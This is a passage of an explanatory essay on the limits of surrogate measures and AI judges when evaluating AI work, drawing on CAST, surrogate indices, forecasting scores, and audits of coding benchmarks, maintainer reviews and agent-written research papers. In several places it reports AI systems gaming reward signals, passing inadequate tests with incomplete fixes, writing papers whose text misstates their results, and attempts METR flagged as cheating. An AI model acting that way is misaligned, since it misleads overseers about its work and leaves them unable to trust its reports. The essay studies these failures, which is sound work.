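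A judge that scored the treatments by reading heart traces would have preferred the drugs. Other early signs would not have corrected that preference, because non-fatal problems such as fainting were about equally common in the two groups.

The statistician Ross Prentice had set out what such an early sign, or surrogate, must do in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate has to be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome people care about. In practice, this means that the surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect. If *S* is the surrogate, *Y* the later outcome and *a* the treatment, then

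$$P(Y \mid S, a) = P(Y \mid S)$$

Once you know *S*, the treatment a patient received should give you no further information about *Y*. The CAST drugs reduced the extra heartbeats. If they had affected survival only through those beats, and fewer beats meant fewer deaths, deaths would have fallen. The drugs must have harmed patients in some other way.

For the hospital, *S* is everything the judge sees in the first week and *a* is the plan. Suppose both plans produce a clean first week. The gradual plan ran two systems side by side, so a missing allergy note would probably have shown up as a mismatch. The one-night plan had nothing to compare its records with. A clean week is therefore much more reassuring about the gradual plan than about the one-night plan, so the first week fails the criterion.

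Molenberghs et al. (2002) note that Prentice's conditions are not straightforward to verify, and that his practical version matches his definition only when the outcomes are binary, such as alive or dead. Verifying the conditions directly also requires data on the late outcome, which the surrogate was meant to replace.

An early sign can also mislead outside the group in which researchers studied it. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that doctors overgeneralised from CAST. Most patients in that trial had recently had a heart attack, and relatively few had had their blocked arteries treated, yet guidelines extended the warning to related drugs and other heart conditions without relevant data. The hospital could likewise be too cautious or too lenient if it judged all migrations by one old migration that failed.

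### Combining several early signs

Economists face the same delay when they evaluate job training, because what matters is people's earnings over decades. In 2019, Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining many short-term results into one "surrogate index", which is the long-term outcome that those results predict:

$$\text{index} = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S_1, S_2, \dots, S_k\,]$$

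Researchers use older records that contain both early and late results to learn how the early signs predict the long-term outcome. They then compute the index, which is the predicted long-term outcome, for people in a new experiment and compare the treated group with the control group. If the early signs together satisfy Prentice's condition, and the same relationship holds in the old records and the new experiment, the difference in the index between the groups equals the long-term effect. Researchers could have used the first year and a half of data from a job-training programme in California to estimate its effect on employment over nine years.

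A hospital group with records of several hundred migrations could similarly use mismatched records, nurses' corrections and help desk calls in the first week to predict prescribing errors over the next year. Combining several signs is less likely to mislead than relying on one, because a migration is less likely to affect patients in a way that none of them detects.

However, no one had trained the California programme to raise the index. A policy rewarded for reducing help-desk calls can do so by making the new system easier to use or by making the help desk harder to find. The old records contain no migrations that made the help desk harder to find, so the index would rise in both cases. Early signs are therefore more reliable for checking a policy than for training it, and the hospital would have to keep comparing the index with outcomes a year later.

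### How far ahead language models can forecast

All of these methods depend on good forecasts. Researchers often measure forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over many events, where *p* is the forecast probability of an event and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and forecasting 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

By this measure, language models have improved quickly on questions about world events. *Foresight Arena* (2026) collects 2024 scores of 0.136 for the best model without access to human forecasts, 0.121 for the general public, and 0.096 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. A year later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system whose forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters.

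Forecasts usually become less accurate as the event gets further away. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asked models about events in simulated worlds, where the answers are available without waiting years, and found that questions about the more distant future were harder. Averaged over all distances, nine selected models scored between 0.220 for GPT-5.1 and 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so some of them did worse than answering 50 percent every time. Newer models may well do better.

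*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which compared models with prediction markets, also found that forecasts improved closer to the event. Some models beat the market well before the event, but the market did better near the end because it absorbed breaking news faster. A judge that must decide early may therefore be less accurate than it would be later, but still be one of the better forecasters available.

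The pattern has exceptions. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained for the task scored 56.4 on short horizons and 52.3 on long ones, where higher is better. GLM-5.3, a general model, scored 48.9 and 57.4, so a developer can't assume that the best short-range forecaster is also the best long-range one.

A good average score may also hide the errors that matter most to the hospital. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a low Brier score does not show how much information a model has about each question, and compares models with a forecast that ignores the question and gives the base rate (how often such events happen). Suppose 3 percent of one-night migrations fail. Forecasting 3 percent every time gives an expected Brier score of 0.0291, which looks excellent even though the forecast uses no information about any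 particular hospital. A judge that forecasts 0.5 percent every time has an expected score of 0.0297. The scores barely differ, yet forecasting 0.5 percent instead of 3 percent made the hospital choose the wrong plan when we multiplied probabilities by values.

Most of these scores come from questions about what will happen, but the hospital's judge has to estimate what would happen under each of two plans, only one of which the hospital will carry out. Simulated worlds are well suited to testing this because researchers can run both plans from the same starting point.

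### Effects that nobody can foresee

Even an excellent forecaster can foresee only some of an action's consequences. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the right action is the one with the best consequences. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Actions that affect who is born have consequences that keep spreading for as long as there are people. The consequences we can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total, so we have almost no idea which actions are best.

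The hospital's choice has effects of this kind too. For example, one migration plan could keep a nurse at work ten minutes longer, so that she misses her bus and meets someone she would otherwise never have met. If they have children, their great-grandchildren may do great good or great harm.

The usual reply is that a decision should depend on expected consequences, and that unforeseeable ones cancel out. We have no reason to think that missing the bus is more likely to lead to a terrible great-grandchild than catching it. For every way unforeseeable effects could make one plan turn out better, there is an equally likely way they could make the other turn out better. The actual difference in these effects may be enormous, but the expected difference is zero, so the judge can ignore it and compare the risks of a wrong dose.

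Hilary Greaves (2016) accepted a version of this reply for cases like the bus, which she called simple cluelessness. She argued that the reply fails for complex cluelessness, where we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. Her example was giving to a charity that saves children's lives, which may change a population's size in ways that could be good or bad for the people in it.

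If the one-night migration goes well and forty other hospitals copy it, thousands of nurses could be spared weeks of double entry. But a whole region could also come to depend on one supplier, and a single fault could then stop prescriptions everywhere. Unlike the possibilities in the nurse's bus example, these are not symmetrical, and there may be no evidence for deciding how much weight to give each.

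Engineers and pharmacists can't predict these consequences either, so this alone is not a reason to prefer human judges. But a frozen judge that slightly favours the optimistic guess will favour it every time, and training will teach the policy to act on that guess consistently, whereas forty hospital boards would probably have guessed differently from one another. A developer could limit this by having the judge give two plans the same score whenever its preference depends on such a guess. When training credits each plan by comparison with the others, equal scores don't push the policy towards either one.

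## What has been observed when judges assess real code, research and agent work

Verdicts on code, proofs and research papers are easier to check than verdicts on how a migration plan will affect later generations, because people can often compare them with firmer evidence within weeks. In 2025 and 2026, several groups made such comparisons for verdicts on the work of capable systems. Some of the verdicts came from language models, and others came from test suites or people, which developers usually treat as the standard a language model has to meet.

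### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, then writes a change. Hidden tests grade the change. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and the rest check that the change breaks nothing else.

In 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems to screen out flawed ones, and kept 500, which it called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of these, or about 82 problems, which is 16 percent of the whole benchmark.

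In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task did not mention. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but its tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gave the function any other name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

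GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the project's release notes. The tests required this parameter, but the task did not specify it. A pass on such a task may only show that the model had seen the answer in training.

The audit started from problems that a strong model kept failing, so it was good at finding tests that reject correct work but poor at finding ones that accept bad work. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since the flawed tests lowered its own models' scores.

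OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed. In one, AI agents ran the tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 tasks were broken. In the other, five engineers looked at each task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

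The two reviews allow a rare comparison of AI-assisted and human judgment on the same real material. They differed most on tests that check too little and so let an incomplete fix pass. Engineers chose this label more often than any other for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, while the agent-assisted review chose it for 4.1 percent, about 30 tasks. The agents therefore seem to have overlooked the flaw that does the most damage in training, because a policy rewarded by such tests learns that incomplete fixes are enough.

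The engineers' count also has limits. They could read the automated analysis after forming a first opinion, so the two reviews were not fully independent. They also never saw the 445 tasks that the filter passed, and nobody knows how many of those are broken.

### What maintainers would merge

Even perfect tests check only what the code does, but a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also have to read and repair the code for years. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by five models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. Of the 296, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

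The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. To measure that strictness, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they approved only 68 percent. METR therefore divided every approval rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes were approved 34 percent of the time scored 50 percent.

Many of the rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others were for changes that passed every test but broke other code or did not fix the reported problem.

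A maintainer's verdict is also not ground truth, since only 68 percent of the human changes passed a second review by people who work on the same projects. Maintainers notice more than tests do, but they disagree with one another about how much a flaw matters.

METR also checked for the opposite error, in which the tests reject acceptable work. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found this error on only one problem. METR and OpenAI looked at different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. OpenAI's engineers examined problems that a strong model repeatedly failed, and asked whether the tests excluded correct code. METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge a particular change, and a change that the tests failed unfairly could still be too poor to merge.

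METR does not claim that the models could not do better. Each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after the maintainers comment on it. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

### Reviewing twice as much code

A company whose developers all use AI has far more code to review than the 296 changes that four maintainers can read. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The company officially measured output by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

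The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before the increase | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
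| A review with a person's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without a comment. People did about as much careful reviewing as before, and most of the extra code went to automated reviewers or received a quick approval.

The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed nearly the same, as did the share that undid an earlier change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that both measures are weak. A steady merge rate is little evidence of quality when the people deciding what to merge are reading less of the code. Developers undo a change only after somebody notices a fault and thinks it is serious enough, so the share of undone changes would not reveal code that is slowly becoming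 harder to maintain. Worse reviewing could harm the product later without changing this share, which makes it the kind of early sign that misled heart doctors in the CAST trial.

Nobody checked the automated reviewers' verdicts against a more reliable standard, so the study contains almost no evidence about whether the reviewers were good enough. It does show how quickly a company came to rely on them. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and firms with tighter budgets might have changed less.

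*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a milder version of the pattern in open-source projects for AI research. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI throughout the period. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 points lower. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very productive accounts may explain it. Among accounts the paper calls fleet operators, the rate was already only about 50 percent before developers had agents, and it then fell below 30 percent.

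### Research papers and their reviewers

Research is harder to check than code because nobody can write tests for whether a finding is worth publishing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to produce its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original paper, and so knew the subject unusually well, then graded the agent's paper.

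Both graders rejected the agents' work, scoring it 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests and presented weak negative results as findings.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which did rather well. One was given only the finished paper and a conference review form. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. On one paper, both the human grader and the AI reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals, seen them fail and concluded that no signal could work.

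The main difference was how much weight each objection received. The AI reviews listed the most damaging faults among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important, adding caveats when they needed a new approach. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its opinion too much weight in their final reports.

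Kirgis and colleagues point out that these results don't establish how accurate the AI reviewers were. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would have had the same record. The human graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question.

Testing an AI reviewer's accuracy also requires good papers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, ran the Stanford tool on 200 human-written papers submitted to another leading conference, ICLR 2025, which had accepted half of them. They also ran it on 117 papers that three AI agents had written on 13 computer science topics. The tool reads only the manuscript and scores it from 0 to 10.

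| Papers | Stanford tool's average score | Human reviewers' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by ICLR | 5.59 | 6.54 |
| Rejected by ICLR | 5.34 | 5.02 |
| Written by Claude Code | 5.45 | none |

Papers by Claude Code, an Anthropic agent, appear to match the average human submission, which scored 5.42 when weighted by ICLR's acceptance rate. However, an average score from the reviewing tool is weak evidence that a paper is better than those ICLR rejected, because the tool scored accepted papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones. Human reviewers separated them by 1.52 points.

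Zhang and colleagues also read each of the tool's reviews and classified it as favouring acceptance or rejection. The reviews favoured 76 percent of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52 percent of those it had rejected, which gives a balanced accuracy of 62 percent. Conference decisions are a noisy standard, though. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, disagreed about a quarter of them, and would each have rejected about half of what the other accepted. Those figures imply that one committee's decisions would predict the other's with a balanced accuracy of only about 67 percent. The comparison is rough because the conferences differ, but it suggests that the tool did better on human papers than the 62 percent figure alone implies.

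The tool did worse on the agents' papers because the manuscripts did not contain the evidence of their flaws. When reviewing agents could also read the code and logs, the average score fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code and by 0.42 for Codex, an OpenAI agent. Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. Two of the researchers then together inspected every paper and found that the text did not match the results or the code in 31 percent of Claude Code's papers, 5 percent of Codex's and 77 percent of those by a third agent, Kimi Code. As the bound on balanced accuracy implies, a more capable judge reading the same manuscripts could not have recovered information missing from them.

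The researchers thought none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. They mainly checked whether the papers were truthful, because they could verify that against the files, and left novelty to the automated scores. They also noticed that AI reviewers gave papers credit for honestly reporting negative results, which human reviewers would not have counted as a strength. More access to the code would not remove this difference in values.

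### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics has a check that no other research field has. In the programming language Lean, a person or a model can write a proof so precisely that a small program verifies every step, so the reader does not have to trust the author or follow the argument.

Without such a proof, specialists have to check the results. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* and noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and this time the model had also written a Lean proof of every result. Finding the ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at OpenAI's prices for a comparable model.

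Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August proofs used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had announced that nobody had made progress on the problems for at least a decade. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from definitions and earlier results, but not whether somebody else had the main idea first or how much credit they deserve. People had helped to prepare the manuscripts, so the missing citations may not have been the model's fault alone.

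A Lean proof still saves most of the work of checking whether a result is correct. A mathematician who doubts the result must check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, which may take a page or two of reading. Without a Lean proof, they would have to read the whole argument, and each subject has few specialists.

### A benchmark that two models certified

Judges can also assess the tests that researchers use on other judges. Xu built a benchmark in which an assistant tells a customer some personal detail, and a judge must decide whether it belongs to that customer or to somebody else. Xu wanted to show that a single record gives the judge no clue. For the first version, Xu wrote a pair of values by hand for each of 40 kinds of detail, then asked two frontier models to confirm that the records gave nothing away, and both certified all 40.

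A sign test showed that they were wrong. In 28 of the pairs, one value was clearly larger or later than the other, and in 25 of those the larger or later value belonged to the other customer. A fair coin would produce a result at least this lopsided about three times in 100,000. A judge could therefore do better than chance by distrusting larger or later values, without understanding anything about the customers.

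Xu replaced the handwritten pairs with values assigned at random, and three of the paper's findings no longer held. One was that models reached 90 percent accuracy when they could see the customer's true record. With random values they reached 68.2 percent, because they had been relying on the size of the handwritten values.

Each of the 40 items looked reasonable on its own, and the flaw appeared only in the pattern across them. Both models missed it, as did Xu, who had written the pairs. No panel of people attempted the same certification, so the case does not show that people would have done better. The sign test takes a few minutes, but someone has to suspect this particular bias before running it.

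### Scoring an attempt that breaks the rules

In the cases so far, someone could find out that a verdict was wrong. METR (2026) met a different kind of disagreement in June, when it estimated the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts it had classified as cheating.

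| How METR counted the flagged attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the flagged attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model.

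Which row to use depends on what the estimate is for. Reading the logs more carefully would not settle it, because all three estimates use the same attempts with the same classifications. An employer who wants to know how much acceptable work the model will do should count the flagged attempts as failures. It is harder to estimate the most the model could do, because an attempt that broke the rules does not show whether the model could have succeeded by following them. That estimate may be too low if such attempts count as failures and too high if they count as successes.

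The word "cheating" also both describes and evaluates. METR had to decide which attempts deserved the label before anyone could choose a row.

### Who can afford an outside check

The cost of these checks varied enormously, and it depended mostly on whether somebody could state the question exactly.

| Verdict | What it took to check it |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified's tests are fair | At least 828 reviews by engineers |
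| SWE-bench Pro's tests are fair | 1,430 reviews by engineers, on flagged tasks alone |
| An agent's change is good because it passes the tests | Four maintainers reading 296 changes |
| An agent's paper answers the research question | Authors who had spent months on the same question |
| A theorem follows from its definitions | A program, once somebody has written the Lean proof |
| A benchmark's items contain no clue | One calculation on 28 pairs |

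The simple checks in the last two rows cover narrow factual questions. The others needed experts, most of whom had help that would not exist for new work. The engineers could see existing human-written fixes, and the authors could compare the agents' papers with their own results. Experts without such help may not be much more reliable than the judge they are checking, as the two NeurIPS committees showed.

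An AI developer, a nonprofit and universities paid for the expert checks, on samples of a few hundred items or fewer. The company that He and colleagues studied had generous budgets, but people still read a smaller share of its output as that output grew. A hospital that receives one migration plan a year could afford a panel of pharmacists and engineers to review it. A hospital whose agents change its systems a hundred times a day could not afford a panel for each change, and would probably use an AI reviewer for most of them.

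These cases don't show how often judges are wrong in ordinary use, because each was found when somebody had a reason to look again. OpenAI's audits, for example, deliberately began with tasks that seemed suspicious. A random sample would be more informative, and it would not need to grow with the policy's output. If experts examined 100 randomly chosen changes that the judge had approved and found nothing wrong, the hospital could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 percent of all approved changes were bad. This would help the hospital decide how far to trust its judge, but bad changes outside the sample would still go through.
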